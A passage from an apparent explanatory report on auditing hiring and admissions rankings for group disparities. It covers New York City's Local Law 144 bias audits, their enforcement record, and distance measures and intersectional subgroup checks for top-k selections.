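The four-fifths rule has lost much of its federal backing. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the legal doctrine behind the rule. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. An order or memo cannot repeal the doctrine,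 because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. The pressure on makers of hiring software now comes largely from private lawsuits and the states. Mills describes the Workday case as a test of whether a software vendor can face discrimination claims under state law.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City went further than the federal guidelines by requiring employers to publish their ratios. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

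The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions* divide each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category, as the federal guidelines do. The audit does not cover income, age or disability, so *Null Compliance* (2024), a paper on the law, calls it a "disparate impact audit" rather than a "bias audit".

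Many tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the city uses a *scoring rate*, the fraction of a category that scores above the median of everyone the tool scored. The impact ratio is each category's scoring rate divided by the highest category's rate. In effect, the auditor treats the top half of the ranking as selected.

In the worked example in the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Among them, 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median. That is 50 men and 34 women, 84 people in total, or half the sample. The women's impact ratio is 0.82.

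A median cut-off is useful to a regulator because it gives one comparable figure for tools with different score ranges, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and auditors do not need to know how employers used the scores. But few employers interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose 130 of the 300 low-income applicants in the running example were in the top half. Their scoring rate would be 43%, against 53% for the others, a ratio of 0.82. The same ranking gives a ratio of 0.58 for the 100 places, but the audit would not report it.

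Coarse scores can also make the impact ratio undefined. If more than half the candidates get the highest possible mark, the median is that mark and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, so the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

The city's treatment of small categories is also awkward. An auditor may leave any category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratio calculations, but must justify the omission and publish the category's size and rate. The exception exists because one decision can change a small category's ratio substantially. In the city's other example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women for interviews. Their ratio is 0.79, and one more interview would have raised it to 0.90.

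That category is also the only one in the example with a ratio below four-fifths, and the auditor could exclude it because it has only 17 of about 2,570 people. A group this small also barely affects the disparity, like the wheelchair users in the earlier example. The ratio can show harm to a very small group, but the 2% rule lets the auditor omit it for those groups. A reader would then have to calculate it from the published rate.

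A percentage is also a poor test of reliability, because reliability depends on the number of people. Among the 168 applicants scored for culture fit, four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the sample, which is enough to keep them in the analysis. Three of the four score above the median, and their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men as the highest in the table. Every group's rate is divided by this highest rate, so white men, at 35%, get a ratio of 0.47.

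An audit can pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' results. A pooled ratio of 0.9 could include a firm whose own ratio is 0.6. The calculation excludes candidates whose sex or race is unknown (250 of them in the interview example), and auditors may not guess either from names or other clues.

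An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144. According to the city's June 2023 guidance, the law does not require any specific action in response to an audit, although the ordinary bans on discrimination still apply. The law sets no four-fifths threshold and no standard of statistical significance. It relies on candidates, journalists and lawyers reading the published numbers.

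### How the city has enforced its law

After New York City's AI audit law came into force, Fleischer-Black searched for published audits, with tips from lawyers and auditors, and found them for only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it.

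The law's definitions give employers a third way to avoid an audit. The law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A firm that gives a résumé score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not have to commission an audit. If an employer's website shows no audit, a reader cannot tell whether the firm uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. The few published ratios are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones, because employers with embarrassing results have the most reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

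The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for telling these cases apart. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well it did so between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report found enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes, and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among the same 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations and the department found one.

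In a statement reprinted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller attributed part of the problem to the law's dependence on disclosure. The department had trouble spotting violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants are supposed to report violations, but they often did not know that software had screened them. Even applicants who do know see only their own result, which is not enough to calculate a selection rate.

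The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. That advice covers all of the department's work, and the hiring law may not get much of the extra effort. The law does not fine firms for a bad ratio, but each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. A firm that screened candidates daily for a year without an audit could owe roughly $550,000.

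## Choosing a distance between attribute distributions

New York's audits cover sex and race, which are categorical, so an auditor can calculate a selection rate for each group. Numeric attributes such as income and age have no selection rates unless an auditor divides them into bands, and two groups with the same average income can have very different income distributions. Comparing whole distributions requires a distance, and the choice of distance can determine whether the comparison shows a gap.

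*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten of the best-known distances between probability distributions. Six measures are enough for most top-k selections, and each is applied to one attribute at a time. Let q(x) be the share of the selected items that have the value x, and p(x) the share of the pool that has it. In the running example, low-income applicants have q = 0.20 and p = 0.30, and the other applicants have q = 0.80 and p = 0.70.

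### Six measures and their formulas

The *difference of means* is Gale and Marian's disparity for a single attribute:

Σ x·q(x) − Σ x·p(x)

The Σ means "add up over every value of x". For the school this is the familiar −0.10.

*Total variation* is the distance that Dwork and colleagues use to compare two groups' outcomes:

½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

If we instead compare the make-up of the selected students with that of the pool, the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. This is the fraction of places that would have to go to students with a different attribute value for the two mixes to match.

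*Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of each value's over-representation, weighting by the selected shares:

Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

For the school this is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.081 + 0.107 = 0.026. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2025). It is also not symmetric, so the school's divergence is 0.028 when measured from the pool to the selected.

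The direction matters more when nobody from a group is selected. The divergence is infinite if any value occurs in the first distribution but not in the second. This cannot happen when the divergence is measured from the selected to the pool, because everyone selected came from the pool. If a fraction s of the pool is selected, each value's share of the pool, p(x), is at least s times its share of the selected, q(x). The divergence therefore can't exceed ln(1/s), or 2.30 when a tenth of the pool is selected. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite if the pool's only wheelchair user is not selected.

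*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the midpoint of the two, m(x) = ½(q(x) + p(x)):

½ Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / m(x)) + ½ Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / m(x))

The school's Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.007, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022), in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists*, prefer this measure to Kullback–Leibler divergence because Kullback–Leibler has no general upper limit and fails when a target share is zero.

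*Skew* comes from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who built it to check the search tool that recruiters use on LinkedIn. It is the logarithm for one value alone:

ln(q(x) / p(x))

Low-income applicants have a skew of ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 and the others have +0.13. Because skew is a logarithm, a group with twice its due share and a group with half its due share have skews of the same size and opposite sign. In the LinkedIn team's example, men are 40% of the qualified candidates and 20% of the top 100. The team gives the skew as about −0.3, but that is the base-10 logarithm of a half, and the natural logarithm in their formula gives −0.69. A group with no members in the selection has a skew of minus infinity.

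Kullback–Leibler divergence and the impact ratio can both be computed from skews. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of the groups' skews, weighted by their shares of the selection. The logarithm of the impact ratio is the difference between two groups' skews. For the school, that difference is −0.41 − 0.13 = −0.54, so the impact ratio is e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.58.

*Wasserstein distance*, also called earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For numbers on a line there is a simple way to find it. Line up the selected students from poorest to richest, do the same for the pool, and compare the people at the same percentile. The average absolute gap is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. It also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, where F(x) is the share of people at or below x:

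∫ |F_selected(x) − F_pool(x)| dx

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) describes the variants of Wasserstein distance. Order 2 uses the root-mean-square gap across percentiles instead of the average, and order infinity uses the largest gap. On a yes/no attribute, order 1 gives 0.10 for the school, the same as total variation, because total variation is a Wasserstein distance in which every move counts as 1, regardless of how far it goes.

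| Measure | Has a sign | Possible values | If the two distributions swap places | Uses the order of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | yes | −1 to 1 | sign flips | yes |
| Total variation | no | 0 to 1 | no change | no |
| Kullback–Leibler | no | 0 to infinity | value changes | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | no | 0 to 0.69 | no change | no |
| Skew | yes | minus infinity to infinity | sign flips | no |
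| Wasserstein (order 1) | no | 0 to 1 | no change | yes |

The limits for the difference of means and the Wasserstein distance assume an attribute that runs from 0 to 1.

### Yes/no attributes: same zero, different scales

For a yes/no attribute, all six measures are zero at parity and nowhere else. If two rankings of one pool both underrepresent a group, the same ranking is worse by every measure. The measures differ in scale, which can mislead a reader who expects the numbers to behave alike.

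The two divergences roughly square the gap. If the school admitted 25 low-income applicants instead of 20, the shortfall would halve, from 0.10 to 0.05, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence would fall to about a quarter, from 0.026 to 0.006. This probably explains a result that Yang and Stoyanovich found interesting. They ranked ProPublica's Florida defendants by recidivism score and then by number of prior arrests, and checked each list for racial parity with measures averaged over many cut-offs. From the first list to the second, the difference-based measure roughly halved, from 0.44 to 0.23, and the divergence-based one fell to about a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.04, as squaring would predict. The two measures therefore seem consistent, although Yang and Stoyanovich describe the second list as much less fair by the difference-based measure than by the divergence-based one.

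The measures begin to disagree substantively when the groups being compared differ in size. In New York's top admissions tier, the disparity was larger for Black and Latino students than for English learners, but the impact ratio put English learners further behind. The divergence was also larger for Black and Latino students, at 0.20 nats against 0.10 for English learners. Skew agreed with the impact ratio, at −2.56 for English learners and −0.66 for Black and Latino students.

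### Three incomes

Suppose a school has 900 applicants for 100 places. A third of the applicants have an income of 0 on the rescaled range, a third 0.5 and a third 1. The school fills every place from the middle group.

| Measure | Low-income example | Three incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.026 | 1.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.007 | 0.32 |
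| Skew | −0.41 (low-income) | +1.10 (middle), minus infinity (poor and rich) |
| Wasserstein (order 1) | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The average admitted student and the average applicant both have an income of 0.5, so the disparity is zero, even though the school admitted no rich or poor applicants. Total variation is ½(⅓ + ⅔ + ⅓) = ⅔, so 67 of the 100 places would have to go to different applicants for the admitted class to match the pool. The divergence is ln 3, because everyone admitted belongs to a group that makes up a third of the pool. The Wasserstein distance compares incomes at the same percentiles. Income in the pool is 0.5 lower than among admitted students for the poorest third, the same for the middle third, and 0.5 higher for the richest third, so the average gap is 0.33.

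This case is the reverse of the earlier one, in which a school admitted only its poorest and richest applicants. The same safeguard of treating each income band as a yes/no attribute works here, and gives disparities of −0.33, +0.67 and −0.33. Total variation is half the sum of their absolute values, so if a school already publishes a disparity for each band, readers can calculate total variation from those figures and also see the direction of each gap.

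Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retiring ΔDP* that two distributions are the same only if all their moments agree (the average, the average square, and so on), and that a difference of means checks only the first. They compare the scores that a model gives to two groups, whereas a ranking audit compares the attributes of selected and unselected people. In their toy example, one group of five gets scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, while all six members of the other group get 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, although four of the five people in the first group score below everybody in the second.

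The same toy example shows a weakness of total variation. The two groups have no score in common, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and it would still be 1 if the 0.4s were 0.49s. The Wasserstein distance is 0.16, because most people need to move only 0.1. Sakai and colleagues illustrate the point with a scholarship funder that wants 75% of awards to go to the lowest of four income groups and 25% to the second lowest. Two systems miss this target and differ in a quarter of their awards, which the first gives to the third group and the second gives to the fourth and richest. Jensen–Shannon divergence rates the systems as equal, but a normalised earth mover's distance rates the first as better, as the funder surely would.

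For race or sex, there is no order to respect, so this objection to total variation and the divergences disappears.

### Bands, outliers and units

Total variation, skew and the divergences compare the share of people at each value, so an amount like income must first be grouped into bands. If all 1,000 applicants have different incomes to the dollar, each of the 100 selected has a value that makes up 1% of the selection and 0.1% of the pool. Total variation is then 0.9 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 2.30, the largest values possible, whoever is selected, even by lottery. Bands solve this, but the result depends on where the boundaries are drawn. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) adds that who decides where an age band begins is itself a question of fairness.

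The difference of means and the Wasserstein distance need no bands, but they are measured in the attribute's units, such as dollars or years. Gale and Marian's rescaling by the range turned a $60,000 income gap into 0.3, with incomes that ran up to $200,000. Suppose an unselected person with an income of $2 million joins a population of 1,000. The population's average rises by about $2,000, so the gap in dollars barely changes. But the range is now ten times as wide, so the normalised gap falls to 0.029 and the disparity looks negligible.

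To check the balance between treated and untreated groups, medical and social researchers usually divide the difference of means by the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. A common rule of thumb is to accept differences below 0.1. If the standard deviation in the income example is $40,000, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations. The $2 million newcomer raises the standard deviation to about $74,000 and cuts the gap to 0.79, so a single outlier can distort this measure too. The distortion shrinks as the pool grows. Among 80,000 people, the same newcomer would leave the gap at 1.48, while the range-based figure would still drop to 0.03.

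Yes/no attributes already range from 0 to 1, so their gaps don't need to be divided by a standard deviation. Doing so changes the low-income gap from −0.10 to −0.22 and the gap for wheelchair users, who got no places, from −0.02 to −0.14, and the new numbers no longer convert into places. Balance checks often compare the two groups' variances too, which would reveal the difference between groups at the three-income school, where all admitted students have the same income.

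A third option is to discard the units. An analyst can replace each income with its percentile in the pool, so that the newcomer with $2 million counts only as the richest person. Ferrara and colleagues go further and use only order. They compare pairs of people on a ranked list and check whether the person with the higher income is above or below the other. They define a list as fair when the two cases are equally common. Their measure is 1 when the cases balance and 0 when the richer person is above in every pair or below in every pair. It stays the same whether incomes are in dollars, logarithms or percentiles. When they ranked four standard datasets by score, the measure was between 0.56 and 0.98.

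They acknowledge that their measure has the same weakness as the average. Suppose the middle-income third fills the top of the list and everybody else follows in random order. Each middle-income person outranks equal numbers of poor and rich people, so the pairs cancel and the list gets a perfect score of 1.

### The rejected, the pool or an outside target

Every formula so far compares the selected items with the pool. Comparing them with the unselected items instead divides the difference of means by 1 − s, as before. It also divides total variation and the order-1 Wasserstein distance by 1 − s, because at every value x the difference between the selected and pool shares is 1 − s times the difference between the selected and unselected shares. The school's three gaps, each 0.10 in size, become 0.111.

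The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no such rule. It is 0.031 against the unselected applicants and 0.026 against the pool, a rise of about a fifth where the other measures rise by a ninth. If the school admitted all 20 wheelchair users, the divergence from the pool would be 0.30 nats, but the divergence from the rejected applicants would be infinite, because none of them would use a wheelchair. Anyone using this divergence therefore has good reason to measure it against the pool, as Yang and Stoyanovich do and as *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* still does.

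When the selection is compared with an outside target, a gap of zero means that the selection meets the target. Geyik and colleagues let the desired shares come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Raj and Ekstrand's *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) lists other sources for search engines, including equal shares for every group and the mix of people who might have supplied the items. Zero skew coincides with statistical parity only when the desired share equals the group's actual share (*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation*, 2020). The scholarship funder deliberately chose a target, 75% and 25%, that departs from parity.

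Suppose half the children in the school's neighbourhood are low-income. The gap between intake and neighbourhood splits into two parts:

0.20 − 0.50 = (0.20 − 0.30) + (0.30 − 0.50)

The school's ranking of applicants accounts for ten of the 30 missing places, and the other 20 are missing because fewer low-income children apply. The pool version, like the impact ratio, leaves out those 20. The neighbourhood version includes all 30 but attributes them all to the ranking. Publishing the two parts separately seems better than choosing between the two versions.

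A narrower reference can instead hide a gap. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) compares search results with the documents that assessors judged relevant, and the LinkedIn example uses qualified candidates. If the school required a minimum grade that 120 low-income applicants and 480 others met, low-income students would make up 20% of both the qualified group and the intake, so the disparity would be zero. The minimum grade would account for the whole shortfall, and the measure would not test whether that grade was a fair requirement.

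Targets from outside the pool can also assign a share of zero to a category that appears in the selection, which the pool's own distribution cannot do. Sakai and colleagues point out that zero targets are likely in practice when categories combine attributes, such as men over 90. If the target for that category is zero and one such man is selected, skew and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are infinite, while total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence barely change.

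### Is the average enough?

Gale and Marian chose the difference of means so that school administrators could understand it, and few administrators could use a divergence of 0.026 nats. The divergence also doesn't show which group is underrepresented. Geyik and colleagues note that if the target is split equally between men and women, a shortage of women gives the same value as an equal shortage of men. They concede that the divergence is harder to interpret than skew.

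Three of the four attributes in the New York data are yes/no, so a full-distribution distance would add nothing for them. It could matter only for numeric attributes such as the Economic Need Index.

If the chance of selection never falls as income rises, the selected people are at least as rich as the pool at every percentile, and the order-1 Wasserstein distance equals the difference of means. The same holds if the chance never rises. The two measures can differ only if the chance rises over some incomes and falls over others. A formula built on grades and test scores seems unlikely to produce that pattern by itself, since both tend to rise with family income. For a check on an ordinary ranking, comparing means probably loses little information.

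Comparing only averages is less safe once someone sets out to close the gap. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average predictions. The averages became almost equal, but the two distributions remained visibly different. A school could do something similar by reserving seats for its poorest applicants and filling the rest by test scores. The poorest would get in through the reserved seats and the richest through their scores, while families just above the income limit would lose out. The earlier school that took nobody from the middle is an extreme version, with a disparity of zero but a Wasserstein distance of $18,000.

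Recent papers give more support to comparing full distributions, though mostly for comparisons other than selected versus unselected groups. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) favours Wasserstein distance because it reflects how much rearranging it takes to turn one distribution into the other, as well as the differences at each point. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that tests based on Wasserstein distance capture the structure of data better than tests based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* limits the Wasserstein distance between groups' predicted values. This matters for rankings because two groups with identical score distributions have equal selection rates at every cut-off. *What's in a Query* (2025), which is about rankings, includes order-1 Wasserstein among its distances, but uses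 it to compare the attention people receive with their relevance. It takes the worst case instead of a total, since a total can hide severe unfairness to a few people.

Ferrara and colleagues considered distance correlation and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which detect any kind of dependence between rank and attribute, including the one in the three-income school. They didn't base their method on either, because the effect of swapping two neighbours on a list would then depend on the whole ranking, making exact optimisation impractical. With their own pairwise measure, the effect depends only on the two neighbours. They did use the other two measures as checks afterwards. On the three datasets that had started far from fair, both fell as the lists became fairer by the pairwise measure.

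The same arrangement would suit the difference of means. A school could publish the signed gap in dollars with the Wasserstein distance, also in dollars, beside it. If both are $60,000, the difference of means captures the whole gap. If they are $0 and $18,000, someone should check the income bands. Parents could see that the two numbers differ without knowing any statistics. However, the Wasserstein distance requires every applicant's income instead of two averages, and it is never quite zero even for a lottery, because 100 people cannot exactly reproduce the incomes of 1,000.

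## Several attributes at once

The length of a disparity vector is zero only when every gap in it is zero, so it can be used to test for exact parity on all attributes at once. When the length is not zero, very different selections can have disparity vectors of the same length.

### What the length hides

Suppose one school has ten too few low-income students among its 100 and ten too few English learners. Another has ten too few low-income students and ten too many girls. Squaring removes the signs, so both vectors have a length of 0.141, the square root of 0.10² + 0.10², even though only the first school falls short on two disadvantaged groups.

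The vector's length also depends on how many attributes it includes. Gale and Marian's four-attribute vector for New York, with a length of 0.377, leaves out sex. Adding girls at +0.12, roughly their value under the city's admission formulas, would raise the length to 0.396 for the same list of students. Adding a separate column for boys, at −0.12, would raise it to 0.414. Race usually needs one column per category, so it can weigh more than sex simply because of how it is coded.

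Squaring also gives large gaps disproportionate weight. In New York, low income accounts for 45% of the squared length and English learners for 8%. Closing the English-learner gap completely would reduce the length only to 0.362, while halving the low-income gap would reduce it to 0.308. An administrator who watched only the length would have little reason to help English learners, even though they were almost completely excluded.

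Overlapping attributes get extra weight. If the school in the running example recorded low income twice, once from tax forms and once from free-meal records, the two columns would each hold −0.10 and the length would be 0.141 instead of 0.10. New York's vector has this problem to a lesser degree, because poor children often attend schools with a high Economic Need Index. Low income and the index together account for two-thirds of the squared length. When Gale and Marian added points to students' scores to remove the disparities, low-income students needed only one point. They suggest this may be because the index already captured economic disadvantage. In runs that averaged over many cut-offs, low-income students got 2 points with the index in the vector and 5 without it.

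The Mahalanobis distance discounts correlated attributes, but it gives rare groups more weight and no longer converts into a number of places in the top k. Reporting the vector of gaps alongside its length is simpler.

### Parity on two traits and nobody with both

Even the full vector can miss a serious gap. For example, a selection of 20 people from a pool of 100 could consist of ten who have only trait A and ten who have only trait B.

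| | Pool | Selected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 25 | 10 | +0.25 |
| B only | 25 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Both | 25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Half the pool has trait A and half has trait B, and the same is true of the selected group, so the disparity vector is (0, 0) and its length is zero. But none of the 25 people with both traits was selected. The disparity for A is the sum of the disparities for "A only" and "both", which here are +0.25 and −0.25 and cancel out.

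The same cancellation hides the opposite selection of ten people with both traits and ten with neither. For two yes/no traits, one more number is enough to tell these cases apart. The four disparities in the table always add up to zero, so three independent numbers determine all four. The vector supplies two, and the disparity of the combined group supplies the third.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering, even when it is unintentional. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

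Admission quotas can produce the pattern. Gale and Marian ask whether a student who belongs to two protected groups should count towards one quota or both. If each student counts towards only one, a school can fill its reserved seats with students who belong to a single group and probably score higher than those who belong to two. If students can count towards both, the school can free places by admitting those who belong to both groups, and students who belong to only one may lose out.

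### Checking every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues therefore want a limit on the gap for every subgroup that the protected attributes can describe. For each one, their measure is the subgroup's share of the pool multiplied by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate:

p × |s − s·q/p| = s × |q − p|

This is the absolute value of the covariance between group membership and selection. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that dividing it by s(1 − s) gives the selected–unselected gap for any subgroup, as it did for the low-income applicants. Since s is the same for every subgroup in a pool, the disparity, the selected–unselected gap and Kearns's measure all identify the same subgroup as worst off. The impact ratio may identify a different one, as it did with English learners in New York.

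Thresholds don't carry over as easily. A limit of 0.01 on Kearns's measure is less strict than it sounds when a school selects 5% of its pool. It allows a disparity of 0.20, and the school could reject every member of any group that makes up less than a fifth of the pool.

Kearns and colleagues deliberately weight by group size, because nobody can reliably estimate a selection rate for a tiny group. This mainly disadvantages combinations of attributes, since a combined group can never be larger than the groups that overlap to form it. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small subgroups makes this kind of method inadequate for removing bias at the intersections, though they still see merit in checking every subgroup with enough data.

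The check must limit what counts as a subgroup, because the rejected applicants are also a group, and every selection is as unfair to them as it can be. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about the people whom a classifier gets wrong. Checking only combinations of attributes declared beforehand excludes groups defined by the outcome.

Searching for a subgroup with a gap is a prediction problem. If a rule based only on protected attributes predicts who got a place better than making the same guess for everyone, the people it picks out, or everyone else, form such a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues used this equivalence to show that, under the complexity assumptions standard at the time, no algorithm can find the subgroup quickly in every case. The equivalence also means that ordinary prediction software often finds it in practice.

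### A target for the combined group

Another approach is to treat the combination of attributes that matters as its own group. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) does this for rankings. In its example, a college weights grades and SAT scores equally, and its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black students. The college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black students, so an algorithm looks for nearby weights, such as 0.54 and 0.46, that produce such a list.

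A class with 200 white women and 50 Black men would meet both targets without including any Black women. To prevent this, Cai gives each Black woman a third label, "Black Female", alongside "Female" and "Black", and sets a separate minimum and maximum for it. Groups may overlap freely.

Cai shows that the general problem is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow without limit, so no known method solves every case quickly. This holds even if the score combines only two measurements, and the difficulty comes from ties. At the New York school where too many applicants had the full 100 points, an algorithm would have to find a set of tied applicants that met every target at once. This is manageable with few groups, because applicants with the same memberships are interchangeable and the algorithm only has to choose how many of each kind to take. With n groups there are at most 2ⁿ kinds. The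 label "Black Female" adds a target but no new kind of applicant, since the labels "Black" and "Female" already identify these applicants.

A few named combinations are therefore easy to include, but someone has to know which ones to name. Němeček and colleagues reject turning every intersection into a new attribute, because the number of attributes grows quickly and each has too few people.

Small groups also gain little from a target when there are few places. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026), on merging several rankings into one, defines a fair top-k list by a minimum and a maximum for each group, and rounds the minimum down. With ten places, a group entitled to 8% of them therefore has a minimum of zero.

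### When groups may not overlap

Some methods cannot accept overlapping groups. FA\*IR reorders a list so that, counting from the top, a protected group has enough members at every position down to the cut-off. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) extended it from one protected group to several, but the groups must not overlap.

Their test models filling each position as a roll of a weighted die with one side per group. A list fails if the die would too rarely produce group counts as low as the list's. Each roll shows only one side, so every candidate must belong to exactly one group. "Young" and "Black" cannot both be sides, because a young Black candidate would belong to both groups.

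Users must therefore cross their attributes and treat each combination as a separate group. With the Florida defendants, two sexes, two racial categories and three age bands made 12 groups. Zehlike and colleagues kept the three that the original ranking placed lowest:

- women of colour under 25 (2.8% of the pool)
- white women under 25 (1.2%)
- men of colour under 25 (13.4%)

The list ranked the people least likely to reoffend, as if to choose participants for a programme that replaced prison, and the original top 300 included no one from the three groups. The other nine combinations formed a single unprotected group, which included white men under 25 even though youth affected the risk scores more than race or sex did.

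Merging the protected groups instead would let the better-scoring one take the places. In a test with the same defendants and two protected age groups, merging the groups moved people aged 25 to 45 up the list but left everyone under 25 out of the top 500.

Keeping more combinations makes the preparatory calculation slow. With six protected groups and 100 places, it takes several weeks, although users can store and share the result. Three yes/no attributes make eight combinations, which means seven protected groups and one unprotected group. When Gale and Marian compared FA\*IR with their bonus points, they also kept only three combinations and used a single district of 2,500 students.

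### Comparing the joint distribution

The most thorough check compares each combination's share of the selection with its share of the pool. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) notes that this avoids double counting, since each person falls into exactly one combination, or cell. Parity in every cell also guarantees parity on each attribute, because an attribute's disparity is the sum of the disparities in its cells. Parity on each attribute does not guarantee parity in every cell, as the pool of 100 shows.

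Measuring parity across several attributes is difficult because m yes/no attributes produce 2^m cells. They also produce up to 3^m subgroups, because a subgroup's description can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. The table shows the effect for 1,000 applicants and 100 places.

| Attributes | Cells | Subgroups (with the whole pool) | Applicants per cell, on average | Places per cell, on average |
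|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 250 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 31 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1 | 0.1 |

With ten attributes, at least 924 cells have nobody selected, whichever students the school selects. The averages also make the cases with fewer attributes look better than they are, because cells are rarely equal in size. If low income, English-learner status and special education were unrelated in New York, English learners in special education who were not low-income would make up about 0.7% of the pool. A school with 1,000 applicants would have about seven such students, and parity would give them two-thirds of a place.

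Once most cells hold one person, total variation is close to its maximum whoever is selected, as it was with incomes recorded to the dollar. The largest gap in any one cell, by contrast, can be small even when a group is short of places. If four attributes make 16 cells and a shortage of ten low-income students is spread evenly over the eight low-income cells, each cell is short by only 1.25 students.

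*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distance between these two. It is the largest gap over all subgroups, including broad ones such as "low-income", so it would be 0.10 in the spread-out case. In the pool of 100 it is 0.25, compared with a total variation of 0.50. The method also identifies the subgroup with the largest gap. An optimisation program searches for the combination of attributes that best separates the two sets of people, which avoids checking subgroups one by one.

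Most of this recent work concerns datasets and classifiers, but the same distance can be applied to a top-k selection by treating the selected and unselected items as the two sets. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) describes a Python toolkit that runs the search. A later paper by Němeček and colleagues uses subgroup searches to train classifiers. The method adds a constraint for the worst subgroup, retrains and repeats, and often needs fewer than ten constraints. Numeric attributes still have to be split into bands, so a school would have to replace the Economic Need Index with something like the city's high-poverty label.

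The new distance needs far less data than total variation, but still a lot for one school. Going from four attributes to eight multiplies the number of cells by 16 but takes only about 1.7 times as many people for the same error guarantee. With four attributes and 4,000 people selected, the 2025 paper's formula guarantees with 90% confidence that the true distance is at most 0.15 above the measured one. With 100 people selected, that margin is 0.97, which guarantees almost nothing.

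## The choice of cut-off and the order within the list

Every gap so far was measured at a single cut-off. The school in the running example has a disparity of −0.10 with 100 places. If 130 of its 300 low-income applicants are in the top half of the ranking, as in the earlier audit example, the same ranking with 500 places would have a disparity of 0.26 − 0.30 = −0.04. The disparity also does not depend on the order of applicants above the cut-off.

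### How the gap changes with k

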